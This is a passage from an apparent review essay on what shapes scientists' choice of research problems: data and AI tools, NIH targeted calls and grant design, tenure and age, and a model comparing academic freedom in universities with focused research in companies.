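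Hoelzemann and his colleagues tested their predictions in an online experiment where participants chose among projects with unknown payoffs. Showing participants the true value of one project could lower individual payoffs by 17% and the likelihood of finding the best outcome by 54%, compared with showing them no data. Unlike scientists, the participants faced a small, fixed set of options and knew that one of them was best. A geneticist who finds a moderately promising gene doesn't know whether a better one exists, so stopping there may be more reasonable than it was in the experiment.

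They also studied research on the genetic causes of disease, where data on moderately promising genes delayed valuable discoveries by 1.6 years on average. They describe this evidence as only suggestive. Diseases with middling early results may have complicated causes, in which case the most valuable discovery would have taken longer anyway. The experiment is better evidence that the effect can occur, and the genetic data show that it might be large enough to matter.

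### AI tools

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans reported a related conflict between individual and collective benefits in "Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus" (2026). They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

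Hao and his colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and calculating how widely a group of papers spread. The range was 4.63% smaller for research that used AI. They also examined whether papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another, which suggests that scientists are building on each other's results. This engagement was 22% lower for research that used AI. They concluded that AI moves work towards subjects with plentiful data and tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones.

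Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who adopt it early may already be more ambitious, have larger laboratories or work in fields where people publish more. AI may well have helped them, but it is unlikely to explain the whole threefold difference in output.

Some of the narrowing could also reflect which scientists choose to use AI. AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists who already work on data-rich subjects are more likely to adopt them. Research that used AI would then cover fewer topics than other research even if nobody had changed topic. Papers that use AI also describe similar methods in similar words, which could place them closer together in the mathematical space even when their problems are quite different. The measured difference is 4.63%, which is small enough for this similarity in wording to matter.

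An unexpected change in access to an AI tool would provide better evidence, as the launch of the Kinect did for motion sensing. Researchers could compare the same scientists' topics before and after the change, and measure their problems separately from their methods. Many of the papers Hao and his colleagues studied used AI mainly to analyse data, and systems that can suggest hypotheses or run experiments might affect topics differently.

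### When does a tool widen choice?

A tool can make each scientist's work more varied while making the field less varied. Suppose ten scientists each work on a different topic, and a new instrument makes an eleventh topic easy to study. If they all spend half their time on it, each scientist now has two topics instead of one. But half of the field's work is now on the eleventh topic, and the chance that two randomly chosen hours of research concern the same topic rises from 10% to 27.5%.

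The Kinect study mainly measured how varied individual scientists' work was, so it doesn't contradict Hao and his colleagues' finding about the range of a whole body of research. Furman and Teodoridis also report that, among authors new to their database, the share whose first paper there was on motion sensing rose from 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014. The sensor drew more people to this one technology while helping them apply it to a wider range of problems.

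The effect of new tools and data on a field probably depends on which problems they make easier to study. Landsat images made thousands of places easier to study, and many of the new users had reasons to care about different ones. A probe for a single protein makes one subject easier to study but not the subjects close to it. In machine learning, computing hardware and benchmarks can also make some problems easier to study than others. The oncogene package had both broad and selective effects, because researchers could apply it to many kinds of cancer but it favoured explanations in terms of genes.

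A cheap tool can add variety to the problems scientists study, even if it was designed for one purpose, because it gives access to newcomers, who tend to bring problems from their own fields or regions. But if new investigators need fast results to win a grant, many will use the tool on the problem for which it already works best. The assistant professor Fujimura studied could in principle have used recombinant DNA on almost any question in biology, but had to start with one that would quickly produce data.

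## Can funders change what scientists work on?

The assistant professors Fujimura studied picked problems that would help them win a first grant, so money does affect what scientists study. But a funder who wants more research on a neglected disease needs to know how much it costs to get scientists to switch to it. Evidence from the NIH suggests that getting scientists to change topics even slightly is expensive and that the change doesn't last. Funders seem to influence research more by attracting and selecting scientists than by changing any particular scientist's plans.

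### Who answers a targeted call?

Scientists propose their own ideas for most NIH grants, but the agency also issues targeted calls for proposals on topics it names, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The NIH usually set aside $2–3 million for each call that Myers (2020) studied in *The Elasticity of Science*. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used calls partly to open up neglected fields and to support risky work that might do badly in ordinary review.

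To estimate how far scientists will move for this money, Myers first needed a measure of distance. He compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications, using a method developed to suggest related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The similarity of two documents, *a* and *b*, is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = sum over topics *j* of *w*<sub>ja</sub> × *w*<sub>jb</sub>,

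where *w*<sub>ja</sub> is the weight of topic *j* in document *a*. A topic has more weight if the document mentions it often and few other documents mention it at all. Two documents that keep mentioning Zika virus are therefore more similar than two that keep mentioning cells.

Myers then examined about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. His model of this decision is roughly

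*P*(apply) = *F*(*s*) + *G*(*p*) + *δn* + other factors,

where *s* is the similarity between the call and the scientist's work, *p* is the money on offer and *n* is the number of rivals the scientist expects. Rivals matter because a richer call attracts more applicants, which makes it less attractive to each of them. When Myers left rivals out of the model, money appeared to have a little over 40% less effect.

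Similarity mattered much more than money. In one version of the model that included rivals, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a short account of the study, adds that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call on paediatric brain tumours will therefore mostly attract people who already work on something very similar.

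### The price of a small change

In the appendix to the published article, Myers estimates that getting a scientist to make a change of one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in the NIH funding they can expect. He gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a very similar next project. A project one standard deviation further away, though most outsiders would hardly notice the difference, would be testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys.

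"Expected" funding here means the grant's size multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a 20% chance of a $1 million grant expects $200,000, so a fourfold increase would bring that to $800,000. The funder could offer $4 million at the same odds or raise the chance of winning $1 million to 80%.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier draft that gave the price in dollars, as an extra $1 million a year. In a 2019 article for a general audience, Myers estimated that scientists would have to expect to receive about $4 million to change their work by 30%, which he called a common amount of change. That is far more than any of the NIH's usual grants provide.

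This price reflects several factors. Scientists who move may need new equipment, which often costs over $100,000 apiece, and they have to learn a new subject and perhaps give up one they prefer. But a scientist who works far from a call's topic is also probably less likely to win, and Myers's model does not separate this from the burdens of moving. The model also assumes that scientists see every call. If a virologist doesn't apply for brain tumour grants because she never reads those calls, the model counts this as reluctance. And because of the pivot penalty, some scientists may want extra money to make up for a likely setback to their careers.

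The estimate could also be wrong if the amount of money in a call is related to how attractive its topic is. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, which suggests that scientists find many of these topics unappealing. If the agency offers the most money for the least appealing topics, the model will understate the effect of money and overstate how much is needed to get scientists to change topics. Members of Congress also ask for research on particular diseases, and they may favour promising subjects that scientists already like, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Myers controlled for many differences between calls and between scientists, but these biases are hard to rule out.

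Even so, the price is strikingly high for such a small change. Myers noted in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus. Funders nearly always pay for research and papers, so a scientist who needs a year to learn a new subject has to find the money elsewhere.

### What happens after the grant?

A call for proposals would achieve little if its winners did what they had planned to do anyway. To test whether they did, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Reviewers grouped by scientific subject score the proposals, but the money comes from institutes devoted to particular diseases or organs, so two proposals with the same score can compete for budgets of different sizes.

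The winners published more than the losers, and their publications were closer to the topic of the call, so the calls changed what some scientists studied. But both differences faded after four to five years, and Myers suggests a lasting change might require much more money. A few years of extra work may be enough for a funder who needs a vaccine soon, but a funder who wants to establish a new field would have to keep paying or need other people to continue the work.

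A scientist who loses a call can revise the proposal and submit it to the NIH's open competition. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. Winning one, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They point out that this fits a competitive market for research funding, in which losers can find other money. The result concerns the number of papers, not their subject, but it suggests that a single funder's refusal often won't stop a project. Because many losers may have obtained another grant, comparisons of winners and losers measure only the effect of one grant.

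Myers concluded that the extra cost of targeted calls might still be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. If so, part of the benefit comes from who applies rather than from the grant's effect on them.

### Longer and freer grants

A funder can try to make scientists more adventurous by giving them time and freedom instead of naming a topic. The best-known example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that funds biomedical research. It funded its investigators for five years at a time, and later for seven, claiming that stable funding lets them take more risk.

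In 2011, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared leading biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with others who had NIH grants. The Howard Hughes investigators were more likely to change the direction of their research. They also published more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

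However, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, point out that the difference is hard to attribute to any one feature of the grants. Howard Hughes grants are larger and longer than NIH grants and come with fewer constraints. Ordinary grants do little to separate these features either. Among more than 200,000 grants to US universities, an extra year usually came with about $500,000 more, and fewer than 1.5% lasted over six years and were worth under $1 million.

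Myers and Tham therefore invented the grants. They surveyed research-active professors in all major fields at the 150 US institutions with the most research funding, and asked each to imagine suddenly receiving a grant for use on any project. The researchers varied the amount and length at random. Respondents then chose from five possible changes to their work:

- pursuing riskier projects
- working faster
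- pursuing projects less related to their current work
- expanding ongoing projects
- making their results more accurate or reliable

Longer grants made surveyed professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. This makes sense if a risky project can fail after the grant has ended, when an untenured professor may be looking for a job. Longer grants and larger grants both made the professors less concerned with speed, but neither made them more likely to choose accuracy.

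Professors who imagined a larger grant were more likely than those who imagined a smaller one to say they would expand their current work, and less likely to say they would choose something less related to it. This is some evidence against the view that scientists would explore new subjects if they had more money.

All these effects were small. When Myers and Tham scaled them to realistic changes in grant design, of about 15–30%, the probability of choosing a given strategy changed by only 1–2 percentage points. A 30% extension of a typical three-year grant adds less than a year, so the result mainly shows that modest changes to grants have little effect on which strategies scientists choose.

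In a second experiment, they estimated how much money professors would give up for more time. They assumed that a grant of amount *A* and duration *D* is worth

*v* = *αA*<sup>*γ*</sup>*D*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>

to a researcher, and estimated *γ* at about 0.8. A 1% increase in money is then worth nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in time. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year.

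The hypothetical grants went up to $2 million, however, and the value of an extra year depends on the size of the grant. The median grant at these institutions is $300,000 over three years. With *γ* at 0.8, the formula implies that the holder of such a grant would give up about $21,000 to extend it to four years. An extra year is worth little in either case, perhaps because professors expect to win another grant when the current one ends. A scientist who doubts they will win another might value the extra year more.

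The choices were hypothetical, so respondents didn't face the consequences of their answers. But differences in the answers couldn't be due to who had won which grant.

### Attracting scientists or changing them

The Howard Hughes study found clear differences in the direction and risk of research, while the survey suggests that grant design hardly changes what scientists do. Both results can be true if the grants differ mainly in which scientists they attract and select, which is what Myers and Tham conclude about grant design in general.

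For example, suppose that 30% of scientists would choose a risky project with an ordinary grant, and that a more generous grant would raise this to 32%. Suppose also that the original 30% are twice as likely as other scientists to apply for the generous grant, so they make up 46% of its applicants. If the funder chooses among applicants at random, about 48% of recipients will take risks, compared with 30% of those with ordinary grants. The gap is 18 percentage points, but the generous grant has changed the plans of fewer than two in every 100 recipients.

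Comparing Howard Hughes investigators with other leading scientists reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the institute may be good at spotting people who are about to try something new. The two studies also looked at changes of very different sizes. A five-year grant is 67% longer than a three-year one. If the survey's effects grew in proportion to grant length, the two extra years alone would move choices by about four or five points, and Howard Hughes investigators also had more money and more freedom. Freedom may matter more than grant length. Many recipients of Fast Grants, an emergency COVID-19 programme, seemed to think so when surveyed.

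A funder may be happy to select adventurous scientists rather than make scientists more adventurous, since it gets adventurous research either way. But the programme may add little if those scientists already had enough money to take risks. It is most useful when it finds scientists who want to do something new but can't afford to.

Changing a grant's terms can also attract the wrong applicants. In 2015 the NIH introduced a grant that offered more time but less money, to encourage new research directions. Myers and Tham's model predicts that less risk-averse scientists will value money more relative to time, and their survey results were consistent with this. A long, small grant may therefore appeal most to cautious scientists, even though the extra time makes tenured scientists slightly more willing to take risks.

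A targeted call can fund research on a neglected disease without getting scientists to change topics much, because those already doing related work are much more likely to apply. That works well if enough capable scientists do related work. If only three laboratories in the world study the disease, the funder will have to pay a lot to bring in other scientists, or train students who have not yet settled on a subject.

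### Do reviewers turn down new ideas?

Funders also influence research by rejecting proposals. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found in 2016 that reviewers tended to give novel proposals lower ratings. Ke and colleagues summarise this and several similar findings. Charles Ayoubi and colleagues found that in a Swiss programme, scientists whose work was more novel received lower ratings and were less likely to win funding. Reinhilde Veugelers and colleagues found that applicants to the European Research Council, which funds basic research across the EU, were less successful if they had a record of risky publications, even if they also had highly cited papers.

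Reviewers might penalise novelty because they concentrate on what could go wrong, or because they don't understand ideas far from their own expertise. But if novel projects fail more often, a reviewer asked to judge feasibility should rate them lower. To show that reviewers are wrong, a funder would have to support some of the proposals they rejected and compare the results with those of the ones they approved.

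The penalty also depends on who applies and what reviewers look for. Jian Wang, You-Na Lee and John Walsh compared competitive grants in Japan with money that institutions distribute internally. Research funded by competitive grants was more novel on average, but only among high-status scientists; among low-status scientists, it was less novel. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, report the complaint that peer review selects "excellent mediocrity", but they also cite several programmes in which reviewers identified exceptional research. Reviewers can apparently favour unusual work when a programme is designed for it.

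Veugelers and her colleagues also found that early-career scientists who won a grant were afterwards more likely to do risky research than those who didn't, but they found no sign of this among senior scientists. Myers and Tham, by contrast, found that only tenured professors responded to longer grants. The results may differ because winning a prestigious grant gives a young scientist the security to take a risk, which an extra year on a hypothetical grant would not. However, rejection might also make unsuccessful young applicants more cautious, which would affect the comparison with winners. Gläser and Laudel consider unsuccessful applicants a problematic control group for this kind of study.

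### Adapting to the funder

A scientist who expects reviewers to reject an unusual idea may never propose it. Ratings of submitted proposals can't show how often this happens. For "The Art of Getting Funded" (2006), Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists in Germany and Australia and described how they adapted their research to the available funding. Ten years later, Gläser and Laudel found that most studies had looked at how reviewers choose, and very few had investigated how peer review, or the anticipation of it, changes the content of research.

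Scientists can respond to a funder's priorities by changing their experiments or just how they describe them. A biologist who studies how cells divide could mention cancer in a proposal and carry on as before, and someone who compared the proposal with earlier ones might record a change of topic. Myers's comparison of winners and losers is less prone to this problem because it uses later publications, but scientists can also word an article to please the funder.

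Funders can also withdraw money they have already awarded. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many US research grants, some because of their subject. In *Republic of Science Grants*, Bloomfield describes efforts to use science funding to govern what researchers say and study, and whom universities hire. He argues that federal agencies have long used grants to govern research.

Grant cancellations could help researchers separate the effect of money from the effect of who applies, because scientists did not choose to lose their grants. Researchers could compare scientists who lost a grant with others on the same subject who kept theirs. If those who lost funding moved to other subjects, the money had been keeping them on the original one. But scientists who kept their grants might also leave a subject if they thought it had become risky, and the comparison would then understate the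 effect of the cancellations. Researchers would also need to check what both groups did in the laboratory, since it is much easier to avoid certain words in a proposal than to change the research.

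## Do careers reward the cautious choice?

New professors in the United States typically have about six years to earn tenure, a job for life. Those who fail usually have to leave the university, whereas a scientist who loses a grant can often find another. If insecurity makes scientists cautious, they should take more risks once they have tenure, and their results should vary more, with more failures and more great successes. The timing of this change should depend on when they get tenure, not on their age, and the change should not appear in similar scientists who face no tenure decision.

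### Before a secure job

In a 2025 study of 45,572 careers across all disciplines, Duan and colleagues found that 41% of postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate) left academia, according to Physics World. Postdocs who published a highly cited paper were much more likely to go on to a faculty career, even if they had not published one during their doctorate. Those who published less than they had as doctoral students were more likely to leave. Petter Holme, one of the researchers, said a scientist has only a few years to get into a cycle where "one success leads to another". A three-year project that may produce nothing is therefore a serious risk.

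However, scientists who changed topic moderately between doctorate and postdoc tended to do better early in their faculty careers than those who changed very little or a great deal. This fits the pivot penalty, which is greatest for large moves. But the comparison leaves out people who changed topic and never got a faculty job. Postdocs who join a stronger laboratory also often have to take up its topic, so the laboratory, rather than the change of topic, could explain their later success. *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science* (Youyou and Feng, 2025) describes the study as one of the few to examine postdocs with large datasets, so there is little to check it against.

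"Thinking with indicators" (Ruth Müller and Sarah de Rijcke, 2017) describes how such pressure affects the planning of research, based on interviews and other qualitative research with life scientists in Austria and the Netherlands. The scientists considered a project's likely publications when they planned it, divided up the work and decided it was finished. They paid less attention to originality and usefulness to society, or judged them partly by whether they would lead to good publications. A publication count can therefore rule out a project before anyone starts it. The tenure comparison is useful because this study doesn't show how many projects would have been different without the counts.

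### Fifteen disciplines before and after tenure

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US professors in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, and compared each professor's publications in the five years before tenure with those in the five years after.

Professors' publication rates rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. They then stayed close to the peak in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, where teams are smaller and laboratories rare. The trend changed at tenure whether professors received it six or 14 years after their doctorate, and no such change appeared among comparable researchers in Europe, in US government laboratories or in university jobs without tenure. Professors' publication rates also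 became more alike as tenure approached and diverged again afterwards. So the tenure decision very probably affects how much professors publish.

The evidence that tenure affects scientists' choice of problem is weaker. Tripodi and colleagues measured a paper's novelty by unusual pairs of journals in its reference list, as Uzzi and colleagues did. Professors tended to publish a higher share of novel papers after tenure, and their most novel paper also tended to come then. But there was no obvious break at the tenure year, and Tripodi and colleagues say they have not shown that tenure caused the increase. They compared professors with researchers outside the tenure system mainly on the number of papers, not their novelty.

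A gradual increase doesn't rule out an effect of tenure. A professor who starts a risky project the week after promotion may publish nothing from it for three years, and most papers from the first year after tenure come from projects that began before it. But a gradual increase would also occur if experience alone made scientists' work more novel.

Tripodi and colleagues also examined whether professors took up topics that were new to them, grouping each professor's papers into topics much as Zeng and colleagues did for physicists. In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of professors published on at least one new topic, about a third abandoned an old one, and nearly all continued with at least one old topic. These figures are hard to interpret without the same count around a date other than tenure. Physicists switch topics increasingly often until about the twentieth year of their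 careers, so many professors would probably have added a topic in these years even without tenure.

New topics help explain why laboratory scientists kept publishing after tenure. Papers on professors' earlier topics declined in every discipline, but in laboratory fields papers on new topics made up for the decline. A tenured biologist still has to win grants and has students and postdocs who need publications to get jobs. Tenure protects the professor from dismissal but not the rest of the laboratory, which may limit how much risk the professor can take.

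### Do economists swing for the fences?

*Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018) studied everyone who passed through the 50 leading economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. The researchers judged risk by whether papers had extremely high or low citation counts. A "home run" was a paper among the most cited 10% of its year, according to *Do academics swing for the fences after tenure?* (Mixon, 2018).

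Both the number of publications and the proportion that were home runs peaked at tenure and then fell for a decade. According to ArtsJournal's *Study*, publications dropped by about 30% in the first two years and a further 15% over the next eight, while home runs dropped by 30% and then a further 35% over the same periods. On these figures, the proportion of home runs hardly changed in the first two years, and most of its decline came later. Poorly cited papers followed the opposite pattern from home runs. The results were similar in the ten most prestigious departments and for economists who took different lengths of time to get tenure.

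Economists' failures increased while their home runs declined. One might expect greater risk-taking to increase both, but it could also reduce home runs if fewer projects were published. Suppose 90% of safe projects are published and 10% of those papers are home runs, while only 40% of risky projects are published but 20% of those papers are home runs. An economist who replaced 100 safe projects with 100 risky ones would publish 40 papers instead of 90 and eight home runs instead of nine, a decline that would look like laziness to a colleague.

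In this example, though, the proportion of home runs doubles, whereas Brogaard and colleagues found that it fell. Tripodi and colleagues also found that a smaller proportion of papers were highly cited after tenure, meaning in the top 5% of their subfield and year. Greater risk-taking could explain this if professors salvage minor papers from failed projects, because those papers would add to the number that are poorly cited. But then the gains from successful risks would not have made up for the failures on average, which is roughly what the break-even calculation for biomedical chemists suggests.

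The two studies agree on the main facts about citations and differ mostly in how they interpret them. Tripodi and colleagues see declining impact as consistent with more adventurous research because novelty also rose. The study of economists has no measure of novelty, so the decline it records looks more like declining effort. Citation counts may also undervalue the later papers in Tripodi and colleagues' sample, because some had only a few years to be cited and highly novel work tends to gain recognition late.

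### Why tenure is not a clean experiment

Universities award tenure to people whose recent work has gone well. Some of that success is luck, which tends not to last. Suppose each of 100 assistant professors has a 20% chance of writing a highly cited paper in any five-year period. The university promotes the 20 who wrote one and 40 of the other 80. A third of the 60 promoted professors wrote a highly cited paper in the five years before tenure, but only a fifth will write one in the five years after. Their success rate falls by 40% even though nobody has changed how they work.

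Selection of this kind could explain much of the decline in impact in both studies, and might explain part of the increase in novelty. If committees favour conventional work, some of the people they promote will have done more conventional work than usual for them in the years before tenure, and will return to their normal level of novelty afterwards. Tripodi and colleagues followed only professors who got tenure, so they couldn't show how the work changed among those who were turned down.

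Other things change around tenure too. Professors grow older and often take on more administration and mentoring. Candidates also have good reason to rush to publish before the decision, which raises the peak in output and makes the following years look worse. A better test would compare professors of the same age and ability, some of whom got tenure earlier because of a rule change.

### Age and new ideas

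*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, by Packalen and Bhattacharya, found that younger biomedical researchers were more likely than older ones to build on new ideas. The very newest scientists were an exception, according to BioEd Online. The study covered nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946. It identified terms that later became popular, such as the polymerase chain reaction (a way of copying DNA), and looked for the articles that used them early. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to build on new ideas. Since older scientists generally have safer jobs, the age pattern suggests that insecurity isn't the main obstacle to trying new things.

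But taking up a new idea isn't necessarily risky. The method gives high scores for early use of ideas that became popular, including ideas that somebody else proposed. Fujimura's assistant professors joined the oncogene bandwagon because they expected quick results. They would have scored well on this measure, even though their choice was fairly safe.

Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, found that among 1.1 million scientists with careers of at least 20 years, the average age of the papers they cited rose from about eight years to about 12 over a 40-year career. Scientists also repeated more of their topics from one year to the next as they aged. The age of cited papers rose faster among scientists whose most cited paper came in the first five years of their career, perhaps because early success gave them a reason to stay with the same subject. Cui and colleagues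 acknowledge that they can't identify the causes.

*How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that senior researchers cited a higher percentage of old papers than their junior colleagues but kept up with them in citing the most recent ones. Senior researchers may simply remember more old papers, rather than being less interested in new work.

In 2026, the same three researchers and Yiling Lin published a larger study in *Science*, covering 12.5 million scientists. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that older scientists made more new combinations of earlier work, while younger ones wrote more papers that scored as disruptive. Both results can hold, since *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found in about 41 million articles that novel papers tend to be less disruptive, even among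 papers by the same people.

The finding on novelty matters most for the tenure question. Most scientists never face a US tenure decision, so if novelty rises with experience among scientists generally, the increase that Tripodi and colleagues found may have little to do with tenure.

The finding on disruption is less secure. Larrègue and Gingras argue that it shows only that younger researchers have different citation habits. They also question the study's natural experiment, which compared the United States with Britain after 1994, when US universities lost the right to make professors retire at 70. American references became older relative to British ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. The study also did not directly measure whether American scientists had become older.

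### Does security come too late?

Tenure might change little because scientists' preferences have already settled by the time they get it. Someone who has spent 15 years choosing problems that will produce papers may no longer notice doing so. Most of the professors in Tripodi and colleagues' study received tenure between six and 14 years after their doctorate. The first major NIH grant, another form of independence, has been coming later. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that the average age at which researchers with PhDs received one rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004.

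The best evidence that scientists' preferences last comes from the papers they keep citing. Pittwire (2026) reports that the paper a scientist cites most often over a career typically appeared two years before that scientist's own first paper. Lingfei Wu, a co-author of the study, said people stick to "a certain kind of idea or taste".

Part of this pattern arises, however, because scientists have more chances to cite older papers. A scientist who publishes one paper a year from 1990 to 2019 has 30 chances to cite a paper from 1989 but only 15 to cite one from 2004. Even a scientist with no attachment to early influences would therefore tend to cite an older paper most often. The most-cited paper may also describe a standard method, such as Bradford's protein test.

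Preferences don't seem completely fixed, either. Cui and colleagues found that scientists cited newer work if they moved to another institution, changed topics or worked with younger people, although scientists who do these things may already have been more open to new ideas. The tenured professors in Myers and Tham's survey also responded slightly to longer grants. But *Post Tenure Agenda*, by an economist at Economist Writing Every Day, describes it as surprisingly rare for colleagues to change the kind of research they do after tenure, even though their incentives have changed dramatically. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with Tripodi and colleagues' study, in which nearly all the professors kept at least one earlier topic.

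Careers can also reward caution without making any individual more cautious. Suppose half of new assistant professors prefer safe problems and half prefer risky ones, and that 60% of the first group get tenure but only 30% of the second. Two-thirds of tenured professors will then prefer safe problems, even if tenure changes nobody's preferences. A study that followed the same people before and after tenure would find no change in their choices, although the tenure system had removed many of the scientists who preferred risky problems.

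## Does it matter whether a university or a company employs the scientist?

Professors usually choose their own problems, even before tenure, whereas a company can tell its scientists what to study. Economists have traditionally argued that governments should pay for basic research because companies can't capture all of its value and therefore do too little of it. This is a reason for subsidies, but it doesn't explain why they should go to universities instead of companies. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) proposes an explanation based on who chooses the project.

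### Freedom against focus

In their model, a line of research, such as the development of a drug, has several stages and earns nothing unless all of them succeed. At each stage a scientist can pursue a useful project that may advance the line or another project that can't. Nobody knows which one the scientist will prefer until the scientist has studied the results of the previous stage.

A university lets scientists choose the project they prefer, while a company makes them pursue the useful one. The company can't credibly promise them the same freedom, because once it has hired them it earns more by directing their work, for example by buying only the equipment that the useful project needs. Scientists expect this and ask for more pay. Suppose they would accept a wage of *R* if they were free to choose, would choose the useful project with probability *α*, and would want *z* as compensation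 for a project they like less. The company must then pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*.

If the useful project succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth *V*, the expected value of a stage is

company: *pV* − company wage

university: *αpV* − university wage.

The company does better when *pV* is greater than *z*.

For example, suppose a finished line of research is worth 100, each stage needs one scientist and succeeds with probability 0.5, and university scientists, who choose their own projects, pursue the useful one 60% of the time. Wages are 4 in companies and 1 in universities. At the last stage, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 100 − 4 = 46 in a company and 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 29 in a university. Success at the previous stage is therefore worth 46, the larger of the two, and the same calculation can be repeated for each earlier stage.

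| Stage | Value of success | Expected value in a company | Expected value in a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 46 | 29 |
| Second to last | 46 | 19 | 12.8 |
| Third to last | 19 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Fourth to last | 5.5 | −1.25 | 0.65 |

In a four-stage line of research, a company does better in the last three stages, but it would lose money on the first and a university would not. Starting in a university lowers the chance that the line ever produces anything from 6.25% to 3.75%, but it is still worthwhile because most lines fail and a university spends less on the failures. On average, a company that ran all four stages would spend 7.5 on wages to earn 6.25. If a university ran the first stage and a company ran the rest, they would spend 3.1 to earn 3.75.

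A line with a fifth stage would not be worth starting at a university or a company, since even a university would expect to lose about 0.8. In this example, cheap labour can therefore justify only somewhat earlier research. Research at still earlier stages would need another justification, such as the traditional one.

Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never best for a line of research to return to a university after a company has taken it over, even if some stages are harder than others. They also show that a company can take over too early. In one of their examples, a line has eight stages and employers can hire several scientists for each. If a company takes over after the first stage instead of the third, the chance of completing the line falls from 7.8% to 4.4%, because scientists are expensive and the company hires only about two for the second stage. This example exaggerates the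 difference, though, because it sets university wages at zero, so a university can hire as many scientists as it likes.

### When the other project is useful too

In the model so far, the project that a free scientist may prefer has been worthless. In a second version, it sometimes opens new lines of research. A company still ignores it, because the new lines are too far from a product to be profitable at company wages. In the worked case, a university would do better than the company at the third-to-last stage if the other projects were worth more than 2 on average.

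This version predicts that an idea will lead to more varied research if it stays in a university. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its main line of business between its first business plan and three years after going public. They call this evidence suggestive but not a sharp test. Investors may prefer firms with a settled plan, and the study did not follow similar ideas in universities.

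Research on engineered mice provides better evidence. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues applied the model to mouse genetics and predicted that company researchers would focus on late-stage projects that lead to patents, while academics would pursue longer lines of research. Murray and colleagues found that academic research with the mice did become more varied after DuPont loosened its control over them. But the agreements that loosened this control changed what academics could use, not who employed them, so the finding supports the claim about ownership of ideas more than the claim about employers.

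### How much pay do scientists give up?

In the model, scientists are assumed to accept lower pay in return for freedom. This is hard to test by comparing different scientists' salaries, because the most able scientists can often get both more money and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) therefore compared job offers made to the same person. His main sample was 66 biologists finishing their first postdoc, who had received 164 offers between them, according to the lecture slides *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015). For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed and rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral research.

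When Stern compared job offers made to the same biologist, those with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. Aghion and colleagues put the difference at roughly 20–30% of salary. In a simple comparison across all offers, the freer jobs did not pay less.

This difference may understate how much scientists value freedom, because freedom can also make them more productive. In a simplified form of Stern's model, the wage that a scientist of ability *γ* receives is

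*γb* in a job without scientific freedom

*γ*(*b* + *φs* − *t*) in a job with it,

where *b* is basic productivity, *s* is the extra productivity that comes with freedom, *φ* is the share of the extra that goes to the scientist, and *t* is the scientist's taste for freedom. Suppose that freedom makes a biologist's work worth $20,000 more a year, that the biologist receives half of this, and that the biologist values freedom at $30,000. The freer job will pay only $20,000 less.

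The sample is small, and the comparison assumes that the freer jobs were not better or worse in other ways. A job that allows publication might also be more secure or in a more attractive city. Stern's measure also combines publication with the choice of project, whereas the model covers only the latter. A biologist might accept a lower salary to be able to publish, because publications help in finding the next job, but care much less about choosing the problem.

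A pay gap of 20–30% is also too small for the worked example to hold. A university can afford a stage that a company can't only if the ratio of its wage to the company's is lower than the probability that a free scientist picks the useful project. In the example, the ratio is 25% and the probability is 60%. If the university paid 3 instead of 1, which is 25% less than the company's 4, it would lose 1.35 at the fourth-to-last stage, slightly more than the company would. With a realistic pay gap, free scientists would have to choose the useful project at least 70–80% of the time.

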